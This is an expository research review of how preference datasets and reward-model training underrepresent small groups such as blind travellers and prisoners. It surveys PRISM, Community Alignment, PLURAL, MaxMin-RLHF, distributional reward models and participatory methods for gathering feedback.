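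People who only lack internet access are much easier to study. *CBDC Stress Test in a Dual-Currency Setting* (2025) notes that online surveys often exclude them and that they are more likely to be older, poorer or rural. But most live in households, and the GSS has traditionally interviewed people in person. Researchers could therefore use household surveys that record who is online to compare a model's errors for people with and without internet access, without needing permission to enter an institution.

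## Whose preferences do alignment datasets record?

Preference datasets affect what a model learns about people, and surveys can reveal what it gets wrong about them. If someone's preferences are missing from these datasets, the model learns from other people's choices, which may not suit that person.

Researchers usually build a preference dataset in four steps:

1. Recruit people, often through a website that pays them for short online tasks.
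2. Collect prompts, the questions and requests that models will answer. Participants may write these, or the researchers may.
3. Generate several candidate answers to each prompt, usually with language models.
4. Have participants choose or rate the answers, and record the results along with some facts about each participant.

A blind traveller's preferences can be lost at any of these steps. She may be unable to use the website, or the prompts may have nothing to do with travel. If she compares itineraries for Istanbul, all of them may centre on famous views, so she can only pick the least bad one. Even if she chooses one that suits her, the dataset may not record that she is blind, so nobody can learn from it what blind people prefer.

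### Three datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people in late 2023. All filled in a survey, and 1,396 also talked to language models (21 in all) and rated the answers. This was a big step from an early Anthropic dataset, in which 28 people had supplied more than 80% of the feedback. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a larger dataset that researchers at Meta collected in 2025.

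In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used existing responses to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart, instead of asking people to compare answers. They had language models turn those responses into prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 (1,396 rated answers) | 3,603 | 2,000 |
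| Size | 68,371 rated answers | 233,319 comparisons | About 500,000 model-written comparisons |
| Countries | 38 (participants were born in 75) | 5 | 20 |
| Languages | 99% English | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | English |
| Recruitment | Prolific, a site for paid online tasks | A data-labelling company | National survey samples |
| Main traits recorded | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work, marital status, English proficiency | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics | Sex, age and education, used to pick a balanced sample |
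| Disability or imprisonment | Neither recorded | Neither recorded | Neither mentioned |

Disabled people almost certainly took part in all three. WHO estimates that 16% of people have a significant disability, and at that rate about 240 of PRISM's participants would have one. The actual number is unknown, as is whether these participants rated answers differently from everyone else. PRISM participants also wrote a few sentences about their values and what matters to them. Some may have mentioned a disability there, but this would identify only those who chose to mention it.

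Researchers have good reason to be careful about recording traits such as blindness, because these could help identify participants. PRISM is public, and only one of its participants was born in Oceania outside Australia and New Zealand. If the dataset also showed that this person was blind, acquaintances might recognize them and read their conversations. Researchers could reduce this risk by making questions about such traits optional and keeping the answers out of the public files.

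### Who could take part?

According to PRISM's consent form, the task would not work on a mobile device, which ruled out people who only use a phone. Participants rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the website hid the number so that it wouldn't influence later ratings. It is unclear whether the slider worked with a screen reader. Even if it did, a scale without numbers would be hard to use by ear, and a person with a tremor might struggle to place the slider precisely.

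Community Alignment provides more direct evidence that a tool can exclude people. Participants over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and many finished late or not at all. The instructions had to point out that the page had two scrollbars. Someone who magnifies the screen or controls a computer with a single switch would probably have had at least as much trouble, though Zhang and colleagues don't report on such users.

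Language and schooling also limited who took part. Participants in all five countries needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company checked their written explanations in English. A Hindi speaker who knew no English couldn't contribute to the Hindi data. Of the American participants, 77% had completed post-secondary education. The researchers also removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks, which were partly based on the written explanations. These checks catch careless work, but they may also exclude people who know which answer they prefer and struggle to explain why in writing.

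PLURAL's source survey used face-to-face interviews, so a blind person could take part without using a computer, though a deaf person might still have needed an interpreter. Most prisoners could not have joined PRISM or Community Alignment because both required internet access. PLURAL probably misses them too if its source survey sampled households, as most national surveys do.

The choice of prompts can exclude experiences as well. PRISM participants chose their own topics, so a wheelchair user could ask about wheelchairs. In Community Alignment, participants wrote some of the prompts, and a language model instructed to avoid physical health, mental health, politics and civil rights wrote the others. Developers have reasons to be cautious about these subjects, but these are the subjects on which the wishes of disabled people and prisoners are likely to differ most from other people's. The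 omission matters especially because many people answered the same model-written prompts, so researchers can compare their answers to see how they disagree.

### When all the candidate answers are alike

Zhang and colleagues found a less obvious problem in the third step. Models tend to give such similar answers that people's choices among them can't reveal some preferences. In one of their examples, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, both groups have to pick a secular one, and a model trained on their choices won't learn that the groups' preferences differ.

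To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to differ in values. Some sets of three ranged from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. Others ranged from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. The fourth answer was the default response from the model Llama-3.3-70B.

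People in every country varied widely in the values they favoured. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models of early 2025, and almost all of the English answers leaned secular and self-expressive, matching the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one leaned traditional in 15% of cases on average, and at least one leaned towards survival values in 30%.

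The 41% figure leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, so it doesn't show that the other 59% dislike what models write. People chose that answer 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random picks. Many people evidently like the usual answer even when they have alternatives. But when people aren't offered alternatives, researchers can't tell from the dataset who likes the usual answer and who is settling for it.

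The way reward models learn shows why more data wouldn't help. They usually treat the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B as depending on the difference between the answers' scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the score of an itinerary is $r = wf + g$, where $f$ is how much of the trip consists of looking at views, $w$ is how much the traveller values that, and $g$ covers everything else. The difference between two itineraries is then

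$$r_A - r_B = w(f_A - f_B) + (g_A - g_B)$$

If both itineraries contain the same amount of sightseeing, $f_A - f_B$ is zero and the comparison doesn't depend on $w$. A sighted tourist may have a large $w$ and a blind tourist a negative one, but even a million such comparisons would not show either value.

### Asking for varied answers

The remedy in Community Alignment is to prompt one model to write several answers at once that represent diverse values. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In sets of four answers, it raised the share with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

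To test whether this helps models learn, Zhang and colleagues paired the prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o simulated a person with a consistent preference, such as always picking the more traditional answer. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers fitted the preference better than the original model's. A model that had learned nothing would score 50%. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, trained with direct preference optimization, a common method.

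| Preference to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models (PRISM's own answers) | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Asking a single model for varied answers helped a great deal, while drawing answers from 21 different models barely helped because the models resemble one another. The varied answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of preference, training method and model size that the researchers tried. Some of the gains were small, mostly when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead of training the model.

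GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, so this experiment shows what a model can learn from a dataset, not what people want. People choose less consistently than GPT-4o did, so models would probably learn more slowly from them.

A bigger limitation for scarce experiences is that varying a model's responses can't add what it hasn't learned. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have already learned about traditional values and just don't express them by default, which is why a simple instruction works. A model that hasn't learned that blind guests worry about cleaners moving their shoes won't mention it in any of four itineraries, however varied they are, so a person has to supply the idea. In an exploratory study with about 200 people per country, participants could describe a better answer when none of the candidates suited them. The final dataset has no such step, but participants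 explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, and a blind participant could have used that space to object that every itinerary assumed she could see.

### Three people out of 1,500

Suppose a group makes up 0.2% of the population and researchers recruit 1,500 people in proportion. The sample will contain three members of the group on average, and the probability that it contains none is

$$(1 - 0.002)^{1500} \approx 0.05$$

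So about one dataset in 20 would miss the group entirely. In PLURAL, which uses 100 people per country, a group of this size would be absent from a given country's sample about 82% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues chose 100 because simulations showed that it was enough to match each country's mix of sex, age and education. A sample can match that mix and still include no one from a small group.

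Three members are better than none, but they can't represent a varied group. If one member in five has a particular wish, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of the three has it. Unusual tastes can also be overrepresented, since each person makes up a third of the evidence about the group.

Researchers can solve the problem of small numbers by oversampling, which means deliberately recruiting a higher proportion of participants from a group than its share of the population. With 150 members instead of three, they would almost certainly find the wish that one in five members has, and could estimate how common it is to within about six percentage points. They could then give these participants less weight when describing the whole population.

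Oversampling only works if researchers can find the people they need. Community Alignment's second round of data collection targeted groups that were underrepresented in the first. The researchers could then select 2,215 participants who roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance the sample on education. The targets were based on each country's generative AI users, with national figures for ethnicity where data on users were lacking, so even a perfect match could underrepresent people who don't use AI. To balance the sample on disability, the researchers would first have to ask participants whether they are disabled.

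Oversampling does not fix the other steps either. If researchers recruit 150 blind people through a website that is hard to use with a screen reader, they will mostly get those unusually good with computers. All 150 may then have to choose between travel itineraries full of scenic views. Their choices would still be a small part of the dataset, and how much they affect the model would depend on the training method.

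### Preferences written from a survey

PLURAL avoids some of these problems by using existing survey responses. A language model receives a respondent's demographic details and their answers to a group of related questions, then invents five situations where the same values might matter. It also writes an answer the person should prefer and one they should reject. In one prompt, a factory worker's colleagues are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer advises against joining and suggests reporting the danger through official channels.

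The respondent behind this example answered survey questions but never saw the prompt. A model inferred from the survey answers what advice they would want. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98% fitted the direction of the survey answers. This shows that the models followed the survey, but not that the respondents would choose the answers written for them. For example, someone can disapprove of strikes in general and still join one when the machines are injuring people.

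The survey also limits what the dataset can contain. The researchers kept only the questions about how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing, which made up 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions. The answers can show whether someone puts family before work, but not how a blind guest wants a hotel room described.

PLURAL did better than Community Alignment at the task its creators set, making a model reflect a country's values. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset and compared the results with country profiles from GLOBE, a study of culture based on a survey of middle managers. For India, training on PLURAL reduced the average error by 27.7%, from 1.30 to 0.94 on a seven-point scale. Training on Community Alignment improved the results moderately for India and not at all for Brazil, even though it had more training examples for both countries.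 The researchers left out PRISM because it included only nine people from India and one from Brazil.

Human evaluators saw less of a difference between the two models. Evaluators in India and Brazil read pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, and picked the one more typical of their country's values. Indian evaluators chose the PLURAL model's answer over the Community Alignment model's 62% of the time, and Brazilian evaluators did so 52% of the time. The combined figure of 57% was not statistically significant.

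A person's preferences can also differ from those typical of their country. One Japanese evaluator in the study wrote that Japanese society emphasizes harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. A model that moves closer to the national average could serve this person worse, as it might anyone whose circumstances are unusual for their country.

In another of the study's comparisons, Agarwal and colleagues trained one model on about 5,000 examples based on Indians' survey answers and another on a similar number based on invented Indian personas. Training on the real answers reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for the invented personas. This suggests that developers who fill gaps in their data with simulated disabled people or prisoners would lose much of the improvement they could get from real people's answers.

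### Can a broad dataset help people it leaves out?

Defenders of these datasets can reply that a group can benefit without being in the sample, since many preferences are widely shared. A broad sample may also keep a model from adopting the habits of one narrow group, which would help everyone outside it.

An experiment with PRISM's data partly supports the idea that narrow samples serve outsiders worse. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 Americans at random, found the group's favourite of the 21 models, and calculated how well that model suited other people. When all 100 were men, their choice tended to suit the population less well than when the 100 came from the whole sample.

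But the experiment also shows how the harm of excluding people can go unnoticed. When all 100 participants were white, their choices appeared to suit the population as a whole better than a mixed group's choices did, but people who weren't white were worse off. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white sample. The experiment involved choosing between finished models, which is much cruder than training one, so the effects in training could be larger or smaller.

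A dataset that covers many countries can still miss much of the variety in people's values. In the survey of 15,000 people in five countries, the values people favoured in answers to everyday prompts varied a great deal within each country but hardly at all between countries. Adding a sixth country might therefore bring in less variety than adding people from the same five whose lives are unlike those of the current participants.

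Researchers could test the reply by training one model on all of Community Alignment and another on the same data without the participants over 55. People over 55 would then compare both with a model that had no preference training. If they liked the second model nearly as much as the first, and both much more than the third, they would have benefited from younger participants' choices. The same test isn't possible for disabled people, because the dataset doesn't record which participants are disabled.

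## Can training serve a small group when most feedback comes from others?

Blind people's choices can be included in a preference dataset and still have little effect on the model. Ordinary training fits one set of scores to everybody's choices, so where a small group disagrees with the majority, the majority's answer usually gets the higher score. Researchers have proposed several remedies, but according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers have not yet applied such remedies to widely available models.

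### How a majority outvotes a minority

Reward models usually turn the gap between two answers' scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, which sets the odds that someone prefers answer A to answer B at $e^{r_A}$ to $e^{r_B}$. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that someone prefers A, and a gap of 1 means 73%. If the probability is $P$, the gap is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose raters compare two itineraries for Istanbul. A centres on famous views, and B on food, music and workshops. Of the raters, 95% are sighted and choose A with probability 0.8, while 5% are blind and choose A with probability 0.1. If the dataset doesn't record who is blind, it shows only how often people chose A overall:

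$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.765$$

A reward model's training loss is lowest when its probabilities match these frequencies, so the model learns a gap of ln(0.765/0.235), or 1.18, in favor of A. Training on the sighted raters' choices alone would give a gap of 1.39, while the blind raters' choices alone would give −2.20, which puts B far ahead. In the pooled data, the blind raters' strong preference for B therefore looks like a slightly weaker preference for A among all raters.

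Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people wouldn't help. B overtakes A only if more than about 43% of raters are blind, because only then is $0.8(1-m) + 0.1m$ less than 0.5, where $m$ is the blind share of raters. Even if a developer oversampled blind people until they made up a fifth of the raters, A would still win.

The next stage of training exaggerates the majority's lead. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. In theory, the optimal model multiplies the original odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their scores. If the two itineraries start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become about 130,000 to 1. The trained model would hardly ever write B, even though almost a quarter of all choices were for it. Real training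 usually stops short of this.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward model averages groups in this way. They calculated that the unavoidable error for a group grows as its share of the feedback shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive. They also trained a reward model on choices that GPT-4 made while simulating two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large and to 42%, worse than random guessing, when it was ten times as large.

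A blind user can avoid part of the problem by mentioning blindness in the request, because a reward model can learn to score the same answer differently for different requests. But if most of the people who compare answers to that request are sighted, the model will learn what sighted people think a blind user wants, so the developer also needs blind people to judge the answers.

### Scores that record disagreement

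Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If mentioning the grants lowers an answer's value by 1 point for each of 80 richer students and raises it by 20 points for each of 20 poorer students, it adds 320 points overall, but 80% of the students would still choose the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of an answer from comparisons alone.

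Their remedy is to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model learns a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer, and predicts that someone will prefer A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns its input into a probability using the bell curve. A large spread suggests that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects how people judge the answer.

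This method needs no group labels. The researchers tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels to distinguish them. When they trained on only one half, the requests and answers explained 77% or 89% of the variation in the estimated scores, depending on the half. When they trained on both, this fell to 53%, so the method had detected the conflict between the two goals.

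Disagreement among raters is much easier to detect when they split evenly than when a small group dissents. If a share $m$ of raters score an answer $d$ points differently from everyone else, they add $m(1-m)d^2$ to the variance of its scores. That is $0.25d^2$ for half of the raters but only $0.002d^2$ for 0.2% of them, about 125 times less. Even a large variance doesn't show who disagrees or what they want instead.

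A developer can use the spread to train a model on a pessimistic score, one near the bottom of each answer's estimated range. This favours answers that few people would find terrible. In the same study, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 13% for the best pessimistic version. This might also steer a model away from answers that are useless to blind people, but only if the estimated range reflects their reactions.

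Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) later found a flaw in the version with a mean and a spread. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, they point out that doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine either one. In their tests, this version did about as well as an ordinary reward model. They fix the problem by also labelling individual answers as bad, normal or good. Suppose "bad" means a score below −1 and "good" a score above 1. If 16% of people call an answer bad and 16% call it good, its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. If both shares are 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2.

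With these labels, a small reward model trained on one dataset picked the better answer in 80% to 84% of cases on a standard benchmark, compared with 79% for an ordinary reward model. But the labels came from other AI models. If those models can't predict what blind travellers want, their labels can't show how much blind and sighted people disagree. Labels from people would be more informative, and collecting them wouldn't take much longer than asking people to compare answers.

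Developers can also use several reward models to represent disagreement among people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward models in which, for any two responses, the share of models that score the first higher matches the share of people who prefer it. It proves that a fairly small set can come close to this match. However, if 20 reward models have equal weight, each represents 5% of people, so a group that makes up 0.2% of the population is too small to have its own model.

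### Training for the worst-off group

Instead of averaging, Chakraborty and colleagues train the language model for whichever group it serves worst. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retrain each reward model on its own raters. Repeat until the groups settle.
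3. Find the group that gives the language model's answers the lowest average score.
4. Adjust the language model to raise that group's score, then go back to step 3.

In symbols, leaving out the penalty for moving away from the original model, the method looks for the language model $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]$$

where $r_u(x,y)$ is the score that group $u$ gives to answer $y$ to request $x$. The method needs no demographic labels, but it does need to know which comparisons came from the same person, and each person must make enough of them to reveal their group. It also assumes that members of a group agree with each other.

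The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answers over the original model's. The figures are averages over three pairs of simulated groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

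MaxMin-RLHF seems to have trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so the fair comparison is with the middle row. Compared with that row, the second group gained about four points and the first lost nothing. Each test used only 50 prompts, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

The method does less well when the worst-off group is also small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the method's experiments with different group sizes and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it came close to parity. With less data, the minority's reward model is too inaccurate, so training for the worst-off group means training on bad guesses about what it wants.

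Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning some general traits, such as a liking for short answers, from everybody's comparisons. The minority's comparisons then only have to determine how much weight the group gives each trait. They tested this on three tasks: continuing film reviews, solving maths problems and replying to a single message in a dialogue. For the reviews, the majority wanted short text, while the minority wanted text that was positive and, to a lesser extent, short. For the maths problems, both groups valued correct answers, but the minority wanted fuller explanations. The table shows the average score of the model's answers on these two tasks, judged by the minority's standards.

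| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training with perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was tiny. In maths, sharing traits did worse than MaxMin once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because the group then had enough comparisons to train its own reward model. The conditions were favourable because the researchers gave the groups a preference in common and supplied each person's group membership.

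Identifying the worst-off group is also hard, because comparisons determine only the gaps between a group's scores. Adding the same number to all of one group's scores changes no prediction. In the Istanbul example, suppose each group's less preferred itinerary scores 0. A then scores 1.39 for sighted people, and B scores 2.20 for blind people. The worst-off group does best if the model writes A 61% of the time, which gives both groups an average of 0.85. Now add 1.39 to both of the blind group's scores. The new scores fit the data equally well, but they never place blind people below sighted people, so the model should always write A to help the worst-off group.

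A developer therefore has to decide how to compare the groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) measures each group's result against the best result that group could have had. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) limits how much a reward model's performance may differ between groups, and notes that perfect equality is often impossible. Equality can also be useless, since a reward model that gave both itineraries the same score would be right half the time for blind and sighted raters alike but would give the language model no guidance.

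### Adapting to a person from a few examples

The groups don't have to share one compromise if the model can adapt to each of them. Group Preference Optimization, an earlier method, trains a predictor on several groups so that it can adapt to another group with little data. Other methods adapt to individuals. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, most people supply too few comparisons for a reward model of their own, so these methods describe everyone's preferences with a few shared components. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a version in which person $n$ scores an answer as

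$$r_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}V_k(x,y)$$

The scoring functions $V_1$ to $V_K$ are the same for everybody, and the weights $w_{nk}$ measure how much person $n$ cares about each. Suppose there are three functions, which reward sightseeing, hands-on activities and low prices. The weights must add up to 1, so the developer needs to learn only two numbers about a new user, and a few comparisons may be enough. The method needs no group labels, and two blind people can have different weights.

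But the weights can only recombine preferences that the shared functions already express. If few people in the training data cared how a hotel room is laid out, the functions may all fail to reward describing the layout, and then no choice of weights will make the model describe it. Mukherjee and colleagues' shared traits have the same limitation. Methods like these should work well for unusual combinations of common wishes, such as long walks and cheap workshops, but they are much less suited to wishes that hardly anyone else has.

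*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* adapts a model to a group using up to 500 of the group's comparisons between answers. It uses these to train a simple classifier that separates preferred from rejected answers by the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The classifier then labels up to 50,000 new pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model on those pairs. Unlike meta-learning across languages, this method requires no labelled comparisons from other groups.

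On a standard dataset, an automated judge preferred this method to direct training on the same 500 comparisons for four of the five models tested. Direct training matched it once it had between 1,000 and 2,500 real comparisons. In a test with PRISM, the researchers adapted two models to participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa. In six of eight settings, the adapted models' answers were closer to the group's preferred answers than were those of models trained directly on all the group's comparisons. The test measured text similarity, and nobody from the group judged the answers.

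The method also multiplies any bias in the first 500 comparisons. According to the paper, if only the most accessible or vocal members of a community take part, the model will learn their preferences instead of the community's.

A developer with a small budget for human feedback also has to decide whom to ask. AI-simulated choices are cheap, but they are less accurate for some people than for others. The method in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore directs the budget for real feedback to where it should help most, based on how well the data already represent each person and any priority the developer sets. It relies on other models to estimate this, and they may underestimate their own errors about people whose experiences are scarce in their training data.

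### Should training play down extreme preferences?

Some developers may want a reward model for each country. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, built such models from PRISM for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand. They start with a general reward model and compare its scores with the choices of each country's participants. They drop many of the choices it already predicts, since these teach it little about the country. They then give each remaining choice a weight of

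$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_+-r_-)/\beta},\,1\right)$$

where $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the general model's scores for the answer the person chose and the one they rejected, and $\beta$ here controls how strongly the method plays down disagreement. A choice that the general model agrees with, or finds evenly balanced, counts in full. The more a choice conflicts with the general model's scores, the less it counts.

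The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries for the smaller of two reward models. The last column covers only choices that the general model gets wrong, so that model scores zero there by definition.

| Training | All choices | Choices the general model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 0% |
| All the country's choices, equally weighted | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Playing down disagreement only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
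| Dropping predictable choices only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Both, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The full method improved overall accuracy by only 1.3 points over ordinary training on the country's choices. With the larger reward model, playing down disagreement gained less than 0.2 points, and the full method did worse than ordinary training. The best version in the table still gets 71% of the choices in the last column wrong. Not all of these choices reflect culture. The general model is wrong about 41% of all choices, and many of its errors probably concern answers that were about equally good.

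Oh and colleagues offer two reasons for giving less weight to strong disagreement. First, when a choice contradicts a very confident general model, the rater may have made a mistake. Some of the most divergent examples support this, such as an answer about slicing a cheesecake that ends in stray computer code. Second, they describe the weighting as a safeguard against cultural alignment becoming a way to entrench biased or harmful content. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

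But the formula measures disagreement with the general model, not harm. Suppose the general model scores a scenic itinerary 3 points above a hands-on one. A blind traveller who chooses the hands-on itinerary then gets a weight of 0.05 (with $\beta$ set to 1), so 20 such choices would count as much as one ordinary choice. The same problem appears in one of the study's examples, in which a Canadian user asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese and chose an encouraging answer. The rejected answer was written as if by a 58-year-old who wanted to learn a language. The general model scored the rejected answer 6.25 points higher, so the formula would give the user's sensible choice a weight of about 0.002.

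How much researchers should play down disagreement also varies between groups. The New Zealand reward model was 57% accurate when the researchers played down disagreement strongly and 63% accurate when they did so only slightly, while the models for most other countries did best with a moderate setting.

When people's experiences are scarce in training data, this design seems likely to remove much of what a developer should want to learn, because a general model can be confident and wrong about their lives. Checking whether members of the group agree would be better. If 18 of 20 blind raters independently reject the scenic itinerary, they probably weren't careless, and their choices should count in full. A separate check can look for harmful content. Checking for agreement requires several members of the group to judge the same answers, and it still can't distinguish one person's rare wish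 from a mistake, so the developer would have to ask that person again.

### Preference training can blur what a model has learned

A model may learn some of a small group's preferences in pretraining and then partly lose them. The activation study found signs of this in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, using PRISM as its example of culturally diverse preferences. In the pretrained version, the average activations for preferred and rejected answers were clearly different. In the version trained as an assistant, the difference was much smaller or absent. On standard preference datasets, the same kind of training increased the difference by up to 40%.

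The researchers conclude that models aligned to one set of preferences are poor judges of other preferences. If so, using a fully trained assistant to label data for a small group could erase the differences the developer is trying to capture. The finding also fits the evidence that assistant training makes models' answers less varied and their predictions on divisive questions less accurate.

But the evidence for blurring itself is thin. It comes from a plot of one small model, with no measurement of how much the difference shrank. Even if two averages move closer together, a classifier can still tell the answers apart using other features of the activations. The plot also compares the raw model with one that had undergone both instruction tuning and preference training, so it can't show which stage was responsible.

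Starting from a raw model also has drawbacks. Basque speakers preferred assistants built on a model already trained as an assistant in English. A developer could get the benefits of both by using the raw version to label answers according to a group's preferences, then training the assistant version on those labels.

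## What does asking the people concerned add, and what does it cost?

Training a model on a small group's preferences requires some feedback from that group, even if only 100 comparisons. Researchers have tried four main ways of asking for it: having people answer a model's questions about what they want, judge its answers, write rules for it, or design the test it has to pass.

### Answering a model's questions

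In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. The topics were which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some people to judge specific cases and asked others yes-or-no or open questions. A comparison group wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. The study had 388 participants.

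GPT-4 assigned a higher probability to people's real answers after it had questioned them, although for email addresses the gain was statistically significant with only one type of questioning. Questioning also worked better than the paragraphs people wrote themselves in six of ten comparisons, and yes-or-no questions worked better than the paragraphs on every topic. People generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing a paragraph.

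Questions can help because people don't think of everything they want. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A blind traveller might not think to mention hotel cleaners until a model asked what had gone wrong on earlier trips.

Li and colleagues describe the aim as minimizing

$$\alpha\, C + \beta\, A$$

where $C$ is the effort people put in, $A$ is the gap between the model's predictions and their real answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each matters. With a personal assistant, the person who makes the effort also gets the better predictions. When researchers ask people to help improve a model for everyone, the participants make the effort and others get much of the benefit.

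As in any chat, the model itself doesn't change. Li and colleagues suggest that the method could help people with rare preferences and people who find typing hard, but they didn't test this. A model might not ask a blind traveller about cleaners, so the traveller would need a broader question to be able to mention them. Someone who types slowly with a communication aid might answer only one or two questions in five minutes.

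### Judging answers and voting on rules

Rules can apply to many people at once. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. According to *CALMA* (2025), participants judged sample dialogues chosen by the researchers, who derived rules from these judgments. Saying what is wrong with an answer is probably easier than inventing a principle, and a discussion lets people explain their reasons. But participants are unlikely to mention hotel rooms if none of the dialogues is about travel. The process only produces rules, so it can't show whether a model trained on them would serve these groups better.

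Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained a model on rules suggested by the public. The researchers, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults how an AI chatbot should behave. Participants voted on each other's statements and could then add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements, and turned the most widely supported ones into 75 principles.

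Huang and colleagues then used Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers against written principles and its judgments replace some human comparisons. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate written principles more easily than the choices of individual raters.

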